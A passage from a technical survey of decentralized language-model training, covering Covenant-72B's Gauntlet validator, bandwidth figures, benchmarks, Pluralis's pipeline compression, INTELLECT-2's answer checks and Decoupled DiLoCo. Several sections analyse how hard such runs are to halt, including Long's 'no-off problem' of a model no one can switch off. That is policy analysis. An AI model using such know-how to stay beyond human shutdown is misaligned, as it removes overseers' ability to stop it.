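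A copied update would pass this test, because it lowers the loss as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each node its own portion of the training text for every round. The validator checks whether the node's update improves the model more on that portion than on random text, as it should if the node trained on its assigned text. There is no reason to expect a difference for a copied update, so a copier's results average out to about zero over many rounds. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by this average, so the copier's score ends up near zero.

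The validator also runs checks that take little compute, and it runs them on a larger number of nodes. Each node must upload its update within a short time window and in the right format. It also sends two weights from each of the model's tensors (its tables of weights), which show whether its copy of the model still matches the validator's. In the earlier run, each failure reduced a node's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row left it with 24 percent of its original score.

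A node's payment is proportional to the square of its score's margin over the lowest score. A node with twice the margin of another earns four times as much, so someone with many GPUs earns more by running one strong node than several weak ones.

Lidin and colleagues gave the highest-scoring nodes equal weight in the average and left out all the others. In Covenant-72B, the validator chose up to 20 nodes per round, and payments were set so that slightly more nodes took part than it needed. If a contributor dropped out, another node that was already training could take its place in the next round. On average, about seven submissions per round went unused, even though there was usually room for three more contributors. This suggests that the validator rejected many of the unused submissions for poor quality or suspected cheating.

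This reserve is a problem for a provider that wants to slow the run down, because shutting down one node would probably have let somebody else take its place and income.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet's tests could miss harmful updates from a malicious participant, who could also do damage with a single bad update before their score falls. To limit this, the software for Covenant-72B scaled each update relative to the median size, so that one very large update couldn't overwhelm the others.

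### One round and the organizations behind it

Before a round begins, each node downloads its assigned text, which Covenant AI has already converted into tokens and stored online. The node then trains for 20 minutes, taking 30 inner steps. Each step uses 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the node processes about 12 million tokens per round.

The node compresses its update and uploads it to the participant's account on R2, a storage service run by the American company Cloudflare. The participant has already published the account's read keys on the blockchain, so everyone else can download the update. The nodes never connect to each other directly, which avoids trouble with firewalls. Cloudflare's servers also record each file's arrival time, which the validator needs to enforce the deadline.

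The validator downloads updates from the storage accounts, tests them and announces which ones to use. Every node downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the same outer step, so all the copies of the model are identical again. The validator posts its scores to the blockchain from time to time, and Bittensor pays the participants based on those scores.

| Part of the run | What it does | Who controls it |
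|---|---|---|
| Node | Trains a replica of the model | The participant, and the provider of the hardware |
| Storage account | Holds the node's updates | The participant, and Cloudflare |
| Training text | Supplies the tokens | Covenant AI |
| Validator | Scores updates and chooses contributors | Whoever operates it |
| Blockchain | Registers participants, publishes keys and scores, pays | Bittensor's validators, and three people who approve upgrades |

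Bittensor allows several validators, each of which must deposit tokens it can lose if it behaves dishonestly. Payments combine all their scores. But in the system that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest deposit decided alone which nodes contributed, and it also gave new nodes the location of the current checkpoint. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and thought that later versions could distribute these tasks too.

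A participant could change the training software on its own machine. But if it ignored the validator's list, its copy of the model would drift away from the others and its payments would fall. Participants followed the validator because they wanted to be paid, and they could have agreed to follow a different one.

No single operator could switch off every node in the run, but every node needed something from both Cloudflare and the leading validator in every round. Lidin and colleagues list the dependence on one cloud company as a disadvantage of their design.

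Keeping a halted run from resuming would have been harder still. Each node held a full replica of the model, which takes up roughly 870 gigabytes with the AdamW averages, at four bytes per number. Covenant AI also published intermediate checkpoints during training, so anyone with enough GPUs could have resumed from the latest one.

### The traffic of one node

Compression reduces the update for each block of 4,096 weights to 896 bits. The model has 72,747,327,488 weights, so one full update is 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Each node uploads one update per round. With 20 contributors, it also has to download the other 19 updates, about 38 gigabytes in total.

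INTELLECT-1 did not have this imbalance, because the partial sums in its ring were no larger than a single update. In SparseLoCo, each node selects different positions, so a sum of the updates would contain many more values than any one update. Covenant-72B's nodes therefore downloaded every update separately. The 146-fold compression shrinks each update, but the total a node downloads still grows with the number of contributors. With 1,000 contributors and the same settings, each node would download about 2 terabytes per round.

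*Covenant-72B* reports that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so that the GPUs spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. It also states that no node received more than 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) or sent more than 110. These figures don't fit together if the limits apply to a whole node:

| | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Data per round | 2.0 GB | 37.8 GB |
| Average rate over a round of 21 minutes | 12.5 Mb/s | 238 Mb/s |
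| Rate needed to finish in 70 seconds | 227 Mb/s | 4,320 Mb/s |
| Stated limit | 110 Mb/s | 500 Mb/s |
| Time needed at the stated limit | 145 seconds | 605 seconds |

At the stated limits, a node would need ten minutes for the downloads alone. The same report counts INTELLECT-1's 112 GPUs as 14 nodes, or eight GPUs per node, and gives the limits while describing participants with eight B200s each. This suggests that "node" means a participant's whole machine, not a smaller unit that might explain the discrepancy.

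Sarfi and colleagues report that the 70 seconds came from a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 participants, in which one "test node" never exceeded the two rates. So the limits seem to be the highest speeds observed on one machine. The discrepancy remains, because that machine still had to download 19 updates. The same problem appears in their test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 participants. With the same compression, the 14 other updates would take about 49 seconds to download at 500 Mb/s, but the reported time for the whole exchange is 12 seconds.

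If the true limit were eight times higher, the figures for the large model would nearly agree, since 38 gigabytes take 76 seconds at 4 gigabits per second. The limit would be that high if the rates were measured separately for each of the eight GPUs, or if someone wrote megabits instead of megabytes, but both explanations are guesses. The test may also have used different compression, or the node may have started downloading before it finished computing.

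The difference affects who could take part. If a node really had a 500 Mb/s connection and uploaded its own update before downloading the others, the exchange would take twelve and a half minutes and the GPUs would compute only about 62 percent of the time. To finish in 70 seconds, the node would need a connection of several gigabits per second, which is unusual outside a data center. The developers describe the run as using commodity internet connections, which on these figures seems right for the uploads but doubtful for the downloads.

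The calculated amounts don't depend on how long the exchange took. Over a day of about 68 rounds, a node with 19 other contributors would send about 135 gigabytes and receive 2.6 terabytes. Cloudflare would deliver about 51 terabytes a day to the 20 nodes together.

### How good the model was

The team compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that were trained in ordinary clusters. Llama-2-70B is from Meta, and K2 is from LLM360, a project that publishes its models together with the training data and code. The other two models in the comparison were trained over the internet. They are INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the company Nous Research trained on its Psyche network. Scores are percentages of correct answers, without worked examples in the prompt:

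| | Covenant-72B | Llama-2-70B | K2 (65B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
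| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B scores far higher than the other two models trained over the internet and about the same as the two trained on ordinary clusters. Llama-2-70B scores higher than Covenant-72B on five of the seven tests, though it was trained on nearly twice as much text.

The model gained its lead on MMLU at the end of the run. After 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, its score was 62.5 percent, below the scores of Llama-2-70B and K2. The developers then trained it on another 14 billion tokens of selected material, about a quarter of it instructions with answers, and the score rose to 67.1 percent. Several other scores fell slightly.

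These comparisons can't show how much decentralized training reduced the model's quality, because the models were also trained on different text. Covenant-72B used DCLM, a carefully filtered dataset of web pages released in 2024, after Llama 2. The developers attribute their model's lower scores on some tests mainly to differences in data and training recipe, but better data could equally explain its good scores on others. Training the same model again in one cluster would settle the question, but Sarfi and colleagues say this was too expensive.

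Consilience shows that a larger model doesn't guarantee a better result. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four possible answers. Like INTELLECT-1, the run admitted only approved participants. Its nodes exchanged compressed updates after every step using DeMo, which also sends the largest values and saves the rest for later. In small experiments by Sarfi and colleagues, DeMo reached a somewhat higher loss than DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, but the difference seems too small to account for scores this low. The run was still in progress when the Covenant team tested a checkpoint from it.

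The baselines were old by the time of the report. Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and K2 and INTELLECT-1 date from 2024. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned in 2026. He thought the interesting part was how it was trained.

Covenant AI also made a chat version by training the finished model itself, outside the open network, on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and exercises. The chat version scored 64.7 percent on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, compared with 40.7 percent for Llama-2-70B's chat version and 45.5 percent for K2's. But K2's chat version solved many more of the school math problems in GSM8K.

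### The split with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, a month after the technical report. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running it alone while telling the public that nobody controlled it. Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, but Dare said Steeves effectively controls all three and makes changes whenever he wants. Dare also said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects and begun to retire the infrastructure they ran on.

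Steeves, who had co-written the Gauntlet paper with Covenant's engineers, replied on social media without addressing the accusations. TAO lost 15 percent of its value within two hours. The accusations come from one side of a commercial dispute. If they are accurate, one person was able to cut off the payments that kept participants complying with the validator, on a network advertised as having no one in charge. The dispute came after Covenant-72B had finished training, so it doesn't show how many participants would have kept training without pay.

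Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere. A July 2026 version of the SparseLoCo paper still describes Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative run of its kind.

Bittensor gave Covenant's former place on the network, Subnet 3, to a project called Teutonic, which replaces joint averaging with a contest. Participants download the best checkpoint so far, called the king, and train it further on their own. If a challenger's model has a reliably lower loss, it becomes the new king. TAO Daily, a site for the Bittensor community, reports that the contest began on April 13 with a 0.9-billion-parameter model and that participants can use any hardware and any training method.

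The first large result was a model with 10 billion parameters, about a seventh the size of Covenant-72B. The competition that produced it ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, and challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. TAO Daily reports that the project's long-term target is a model with 1 trillion parameters. Teutonic's participants each train alone, so they need a fast connection only to download the king and upload a challenger, and their machines have no regular exchange that a provider could interrupt.

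## Protocol Models and INTELLECT-2: runs in which machines do different jobs

Every node of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B trained a full replica of the model. Other projects give nodes different jobs. Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training over the internet, gives each node only some of the model's layers. In INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect project, most nodes only generated answers to math and programming problems, and a small cluster used those answers to update the model.

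### Splitting a model by its layers

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and passes a changed list to the next layer. Pipeline parallelism divides the stack into groups of neighboring layers, called stages, and puts them on different nodes, so each node needs only the weights of its own stage. In the forward pass, each node runs its layers on the activations it receives and sends the result to the next stage. The last stage measures the error. Gradients then travel back through the stages, and each node uses them to update its own weights.

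The software cuts the batch into microbatches and feeds them through the pipeline one after another, so several stages can work at once. If the whole batch moved through in one piece, only one stage would be busy at a time.

The drawback is constant traffic between machines. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, each on a different machine. A passage of 4,096 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token at 32 bits each, comes to about 540 million bits. Sending that at 100 Mb/s takes about 5 seconds, so the trip through all the layers takes almost three minutes. Training requires hundreds of thousands of such trips. DiLoCo's solution doesn't work here, because a node that holds only a few layers can't complete a training step alone.

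### SWARM: bigger models and replaceable nodes

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that this problem shrinks as models grow. Suppose a stage multiplies two n × n tables of numbers. That takes about n³ operations, but the result it sends contains only n² numbers. If n doubles, the node has eight times as much computing to do but only four times as much to send, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting. The paper calls this the square-cube law.

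They measured how busy the GPUs were with a 500 Mb/s connection, first without added delay and then with a delay of 100 milliseconds per round trip, which is typical between continents:

| Numbers per token | GPU busy, no added delay | GPU busy, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82.1% | 60.2% |

These were V100s, which were already old in 2023. On the same connection, a faster chip would finish its layers sooner and spend more of its time waiting for the network.

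An ordinary pipeline stops when any one of its nodes fails. In SWARM, several nodes with the same weights serve each stage. For every microbatch, a routing program chooses one node per stage, favoring the faster ones. If a node doesn't respond, the program sends the microbatch to another node at that stage and avoids the unresponsive one for a few minutes. Every five minutes, a node from the least busy stage moves to the busiest and downloads that stage's weights from the nodes already there. The run continues as long as every stage has at least one working node.

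Ryabinin and colleagues simulated a 32-hour period using records of when real machines had joined and left. In the last hour, the pipeline reached 89 percent of the best possible speed when nodes were moved between stages, and only 45 percent when they were not.

The main experiment used 400 T4s, a cheap type of GPU, rented on terms that let the cloud company take them back at any moment. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on them for about four weeks, and it learned about as well as in a comparison run on 128 much faster A100s. Losing machines without warning was therefore routine for this run, and training could continue at least while enough others remained.

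### Compressing activations a hundredfold

Pluralis built on SWARM and added much stronger compression. The methods that shrink pseudo-gradients don't carry over to pipelines. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that when nodes with full replicas compress their updates, the errors can average out. But in a pipeline, each stage works with the errors of all the stages before it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In its test of 100-fold compression, a model that sent only the largest values failed to learn. Rounding also failed, and it can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16-fold.

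Their own method, which Pluralis calls Protocol Models, relies on the way a language model is built. A layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received instead of replacing it. After any number of layers, a token's list x is therefore a sum:

x = p + t + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

Here p stands for the token's position, t for the token itself and each a for something a layer added. The last operation before each addition is multiplication by a table of weights. Pluralis restricts these tables so that everything they add is a combination of the same 40 directions, even though the list has 4,096 numbers. The sum of the a terms is then also a combination of those directions, so 40 numbers describe it exactly.

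Every node stores the 40 directions in a table U. The sender calculates a short list c, and the receiver restores the long one (Uᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged):

c = (x − p − t) × U

x = c × Uᵀ + p + t

In a two-number example, the single direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the layers have added (3, 4), the sender calculates 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and sends the 5. The receiver multiplies it by the direction and gets (3, 4) back. If the layers had added (3, 5), the sender would send 5.8 and the receiver would get (3.48, 4.64) instead of (3, 5). The method works only because the restricted weights never produce a list like (3, 5), which isn't a multiple of the direction.

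The token values don't fit into 40 directions, and forcing them to fit made the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore gave every node a fixed table of token values to subtract and add back, and trained only a correction within the 40 directions. To look up the right values, every node, even one in the middle of the pipeline, must receive the training text as token numbers.

The software compresses gradients in the same way when machines send them back. It also adjusts the directions slightly every 500 steps to follow what the model is learning, and a modified version of AdamW helps keep the weights within those directions.

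Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, and for the restricted model it is. The restriction could still reduce quality, since it rules out weights that an ordinary model could use. They argue that the effect is small because the same tables drift toward a few directions in ordinary training. In a test with 640 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the restricted model did slightly better than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 12.53 against 12.61. But the restriction makes it harder to change a model's design. Snewin reports that a Llama-style model recovered more slowly from sudden jumps in the loss with the method than without it. The engineers solved this with a different arrangement of layers, but that broke the compression until they held some of its weights constant.

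For their largest test, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters on 64 L4 GPUs. Each of the 32 layers formed its own stage, with two copies of each stage. The GPUs sat in eight servers spread over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. No two consecutive stages were in the same region, so every handover crossed a long-distance connection of 60 to 350 Mb/s. The run was as fast as one in a single region with connections of at least 16 Gb/s. Without compression, it was 13 times slower. The test showed that the method works over long distances, but Pluralis ran all the machines itself and did not test how the method would perform with volunteers' machines.

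### From 303 volunteers to Pluralis-8B

Pluralis tried that in September 2025 with a run called Node0. Snewin reports that 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 GPUs, mostly consumer models, and that many had connections slower than 100 Mb/s. In just over three weeks, they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens. The loss fell to 2.75 and stayed close to that of a comparison run in one cluster. However, 36 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size, and INTELLECT-1 trained on nearly 30 times as many.

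Nodes at the same stage had to average their gradients with one another, and this often went wrong. When a node dropped out during an exchange, the others finished with whatever they had received, so a node sometimes averaged with only 10 percent of its peers. The engineers let training continue and had the nodes average a small part of their weights every five steps to reduce the differences between them. They also found that new nodes slowed the run, because the routing programs had been giving newcomers work first to measure their speed, and slow machines kept joining and leaving.

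Node0 had only a weak defense against cheating, because it checked that participants were running the right software but not that their results were correct. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a way to check the work of such a run stage by stage.

The next run, Pluralis-8B, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens over 40 days in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same GPU capacity would have, and its final loss was close to that of a centralized comparison run.

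In a snapshot taken during the run, Pluralis's own dashboard showed the company supplying 92 percent of the computing power and volunteer contributors 8 percent. Pluralis also kept the most important jobs. It ran the first and last of the model's seven stages on cloud servers, and contributors could join only the five in between. At every stage, only Pluralis nodes could calculate the averages, because a contributor that left halfway through would have spoiled the result for everybody. Pluralis also controlled the Authorizer, the single program that admitted new nodes and assigned them to stages.

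Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized." Pluralis could have stopped it at any time. If one cloud company hosted all the machines for the first or last stage, it could also have interrupted the run.

They also say that under this design no single party ever has the complete weights. That is true of the contributors, who each received one stage, but Pluralis had nodes at all seven stages and saved checkpoints from them, so it could have assembled the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) explores how to train and run a model so that no participant can ever obtain a full set of weights.

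Tests with smaller models give some idea of how many nodes such a run can lose. Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of the nodes took part in the averaging, and that it recovered fully once the software removed the failing nodes.

Pluralis has since stopped doing one of these jobs centrally. In Pluralis-8B, nodes at different stages never contacted each other, because the routing programs carried all activations from one stage to the next. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that nodes passed activations directly to each other in Pluralis-13B, a September 2026 test run that covered 62.4 billion tokens.

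Another group has started on a much larger model. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports an early run of a model with 100 billion parameters, split into 16 stages on single A100s around the world. The run reached about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data center setup. A full replica of a model that size, with its AdamW averages, takes 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per number, far more than one GPU can hold, so owners of single GPUs can take part only because the model is split.

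### The no-off problem

Avraham and colleagues say their general goal is a protocol that works without central orchestration. Alexander Long, who has co-written most of Pluralis's papers, considered the consequences in a 2024 position paper, *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. He describes a model that exists only as pieces on many independently controlled machines, which can join or leave at any time. He adds in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that several nodes would have to hold each piece, or the model would lose parts whenever someone left. The same spare copies would keep the model running if an authority seized some of the machines. No owner could switch it off, because no one would own more than a fraction of it.

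The position paper nevertheless argues that decentralized development would reduce the risks from the most advanced models through new forms of governance and possibly through unprecedented scale. Long's essay suggests that he hopes for governance in which the public owns the models, everyone is sure of access to them, and a few large companies no longer control the field.

Spreading control among thousands of people could well reduce the risk that a handful of companies will have too much power, but it doesn't help much if the model itself turns out to be dangerous. Contributors could still stop the model by agreeing to disconnect, but they would have to agree during an emergency, and anyone who disagreed could keep their machines running.

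Kryś and colleagues cite Long's paper as evidence that people who work on decentralized AI know about the problem, and write that it has no clear solution yet. They compare it with the release of a model's weights, whose copies nobody can recall. Running a released model on a large scale still takes expensive chips, and most of those are in big data centers where a government can find them. A peer-to-peer network that pooled enough small machines could run the model without those data centers, so governments would lose this remaining chance to intervene.

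None of Pluralis's runs has posed this problem so far, since the company could have ended Pluralis-8B by shutting down its own servers. A contributor's slice is also useless without the other stages, so such a run is easier to keep from resuming than INTELLECT-1 would have been, where any contributor could have carried on alone from a full copy.

### INTELLECT-2: generating answers in one place, learning from them in another

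INTELLECT-2 split up a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve a finished language model. The model attempts problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Over two weeks, Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters that was already good at reasoning, on 285,000 math and programming problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

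For each training round, the nodes produced 16 answers to each of 256 problems. An automatic check gave a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a small penalty for missing a requested length. The software then compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers were correct, the average was 0.25, ignoring length penalties, so the correct answers were 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

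Producing the answers requires only forward passes, and the nodes doing it don't need to communicate with each other. Prime Intellect left this work to contributors and updated the weights on its own cluster. After each update, the cluster sent the new weights to relay servers, where the contributors' nodes downloaded them. More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name, so many of them probably ran dozens of nodes.

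The 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average to reach all the nodes. Meanwhile, the nodes kept answering with an older version, and the cluster trained on answers from a version two steps old. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues had tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned as well as it did without any delay. In the main experiment, enough checked answers for a new round were ready about 29 minutes after the weights arrived, and the cluster took about 21 minutes to train on them.

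### Checking answers from strangers

A contributor could save money by answering with a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. Prime Intellect had a check for each of these:

- **Wrong model.** While it writes an answer, the node also records a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A validator, a computer that Prime Intellect trusts, feeds the finished answer through the real model and compares the fingerprints. Writing goes token by token, but the validator can process the whole text at once, which makes checking up to 100 times faster. This system, called TOPLOC, slows the node down by only about 1 percent.
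- **Text from a smaller model.** A node could write with a small model and run the large one afterward to produce valid fingerprints. The validator therefore also looks at how probable the chosen tokens were according to the large model, because text from another model shows an unusual pattern.
- **Answers cut short.** An answer has to reach the maximum length or finish with the token that marks the end, and the model must have given that token a probability of more than 10 percent.
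- **Easy problems.** A formula based on the node's address, the current step and the number of earlier submissions determines which problems a node gets, and the validator can repeat the calculation.

The validators checked a random sample of the submissions. A node that failed lost part of its deposit and its place in the run.

Jaghouar and colleagues call the run permissionless, but new nodes had to wait for an invitation from the orchestrator, a central program that also assigned their tasks. They acknowledge that the orchestrator and the service for finding nodes could each become a single point of failure. The training cluster was also a single point of failure, because without it the contributors could have kept answering problems but the model would have stopped learning.

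### Four times as much generating as training

Generating the answers took about four times as much computation as training on them, though Jaghouar and colleagues also give a figure of 4.5. Epoch AI points out that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as generating it. A ratio of four to one would then mean that the nodes generated around twelve answers for every one the cluster trained on, unless the ratio reflects the hardware's capacity rather than the work it did.

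Much of the surplus came from problems that were too easy or too hard. If all 16 answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, each one scores exactly the group's average, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The software discarded such groups and kept requesting more answers until it had a full batch. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generating answers to become a larger share of the work as models practice on harder problems, because correct answers will become rarer. Even more of a run could then move to scattered machines that do no training.

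### Did the model improve?

INTELLECT-2 scored slightly higher than the model it started from on four of five tests:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These gains are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. Kryś and colleagues mention a later comparison of reasoning models by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They add that this may have nothing to do with decentralized training, because other models trained with reinforcement learning had similar trouble. QwQ-32B had also already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 also didn't learn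 to keep to a requested length, which was one of the project's goals.

So the run was an engineering success, but it is weak evidence that the method can make a good model much better. Prime Intellect scaled up the same kind of training for its next model, INTELLECT-3, but ran it in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI.

### What each provider has on its machines

The table compares the nodes of these runs with those of INTELLECT-1:

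| Node | What it holds | What it sends and receives |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | The full model and optimizer state | A pseudo-gradient about every 46 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B, contributor | One of seven stages, with its optimizer state | Activations and gradients all the time, and 5 percent of the stage's weights every 20 steps |
| Pluralis-8B, routing program | No weights, and it needs no GPU | Activations and gradients for every stage |
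| INTELLECT-2, contributor | The full model, without optimizer state | New weights for each round, and finished answers |

A provider that examined a contributor's machine in Pluralis-8B would find a few layers of a language model. It could tell that the machine was training them from the incoming gradients and changing weights. But it couldn't test the model's capabilities by asking it questions, and it couldn't tell from these layers alone how many other stages there were or who was running them. The traffic is also steadier than in a DiLoCo run, though it still has bursts. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor to Pluralis-8B needed at worst 113 Mb/s if the nodes averaged their weights at 16 bits per number, or 186 Mb/s at 32 bits. Their formula implies that the constant exchange of activations and gradients with the routing programs used only about 40 Mb/s of this, and the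 periodic averaging used the rest.

A provider hosting an INTELLECT-2 contributor's node would find a complete model that it could test, but no sign of training on the machine. The node ran vLLM, which many companies use to answer their customers' questions, and never calculated a gradient. Unlike an ordinary chatbot server, it downloaded a new 62-gigabyte version of the model for nearly every round and sent all its answers to the same place.

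## Decoupled DiLoCo: a run that continues when parts of it fail

Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-2 both had parts that training couldn't do without. In April 2026, Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that aims to have as few such parts as possible. In the original DiLoCo, all the nodes have to wait for the slowest one, while in the new version no node waits for another. Google's researchers wanted to train on so many chips that some are always broken, but the method could also help a run survive a provider that disconnects its nodes.

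*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice between keeping replicas identical and keeping them running to the CAP theorem, a principle from database design. When the network between several computers breaks, they can't both keep identical data and keep working. In ordinary training, the replicas always have identical weights, so all of them stop when one does. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the weights differ a little, so the other replicas can keep training when one stops.

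### Nodes that never wait

As in Streaming DiLoCo, each node (called a "learner" in the paper) trains its own replica, and the software synchronizes the model in fragments. Google used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. Each fragment groups individual tables of weights, and all the fragments are about the same size. A node therefore sends a similar amount of data at every step, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged everything at once after 38 minutes without communication.

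After each step, the node copies its weights from the training chips into the server's ordinary memory. It also sends a central program, the synchronizer, the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. The synchronizer can then fetch a fragment from this copy while the chips continue training.

About two steps later, the node receives the new shared version of the fragment and overwrites its own, discarding any changes the node made to it in the meantime. Streaming DiLoCo blended the two versions instead, but most of its tests had only two nodes. Google's researchers found that overwriting worked better with more nodes, because each node's contribution then matters less than the shared result.

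### What the synchronizer does

The synchronizer holds the shared weights and the momentum of the outer optimizer. It never processes any training text, so it runs on ordinary processors and needs much less memory and computing power than a node. When a fragment is due, it goes through these steps:

1. It waits until at least K nodes have reported. This minimum is called the quorum, and in most of the experiments K was 1.
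2. It waits a little longer for other nodes, for a period called the grace window.
3. It fetches the fragment from every node that has reported by then and leaves out the rest.
4. It merges the nodes' pseudo-gradients for that fragment, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text.
5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all connected nodes.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. A node can train for two steps before it needs the new fragment, and collecting and merging the updates usually takes less time than that. The spare time is:

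slack = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to synchronize

If a step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes one, and synchronizing takes three, the slack is six seconds. The synchronizer can spend part of that time waiting for slower nodes without delaying the others. In the experiments, this waiting window could last up to one step.

For each node, the weight in the merge depends on its work since it last received the fragment:

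weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose one node has taken 24 steps of 100,000 tokens each. A second node has lost half its chips and has taken 24 steps of 50,000 tokens each. A third has been offline half the time and has taken 12 steps of 100,000 tokens each. The second and third nodes have each processed half as many tokens as the first, but the formula gives the second a quarter of the first node's weight and the third half. The third node gets more weight than the second because it used more tokens per step, which makes its steps more reliable.

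The merge also has to work when the number of contributors keeps changing. The team found that pseudo-gradients from different nodes point in almost perpendicular directions, so they partly cancel when the synchronizer averages them. The average of M perpendicular pseudo-gradients of equal length is shorter than each one by a factor of √M, so with eight nodes the average is about 35 percent as long. If seven of the eight then failed, the next update would be nearly three times as large only because fewer pseudo-gradients were averaged.

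The synchronizer therefore averages the lengths and the directions separately. For two pseudo-gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3), the plain average is (1.5, 1.5), with a length of about 2.1. Separate averaging keeps the same direction but restores the length to 3, which gives about (2.1, 2.1). With eight nodes, this made little difference to the quality of a 2-billion-parameter model. With 16 nodes, the average score rose from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

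### How a node comes back

A node that has been away only briefly resumes training with its slightly outdated weights. The synchronizer keeps sending it new fragments, which replace all of the old weights within 24 steps.

A node that has been away for longer, or is new, needs a recent copy of the model. It connects to the synchronizer and waits for the next fragment, which carries a stamp showing how far the run has progressed. It then sends this stamp to a healthy node and asks for a copy of that node's weights and AdamW averages. The healthy node keeps training until it has received the same update, then sends the copy. Meanwhile, the joining node stores the new fragments that arrive. Once it has the copy, it applies them in order to bring itself up to date.

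The other nodes keep training during the transfer as long as it takes no more than 24 steps. For a model with 5 billion parameters, the weights and AdamW averages come to 60 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If a step takes five seconds, the rejoining node has two minutes to download them, which requires 4 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Rejoining takes a much faster connection than ordinary training. In the team's simulations, a run of this kind spread over eight data centers needs about 0.6 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, or 0.15 Gb/s if the nodes round their updates to 4 bits.

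The run also saves checkpoints without pausing. The synchronizer saves its own state and attaches a marker to its next messages, and each node saves its weights and AdamW averages when the marker arrives. The synchronizer also saves any messages that were still in transit. It leaves failed nodes out of the checkpoint, and if the run restarts from that checkpoint, those nodes copy their state from the other nodes. If a provider disconnected a node and kept its files, the operator could therefore still make a usable checkpoint or resume from one.

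### Failures on 1.2 million simulated chips

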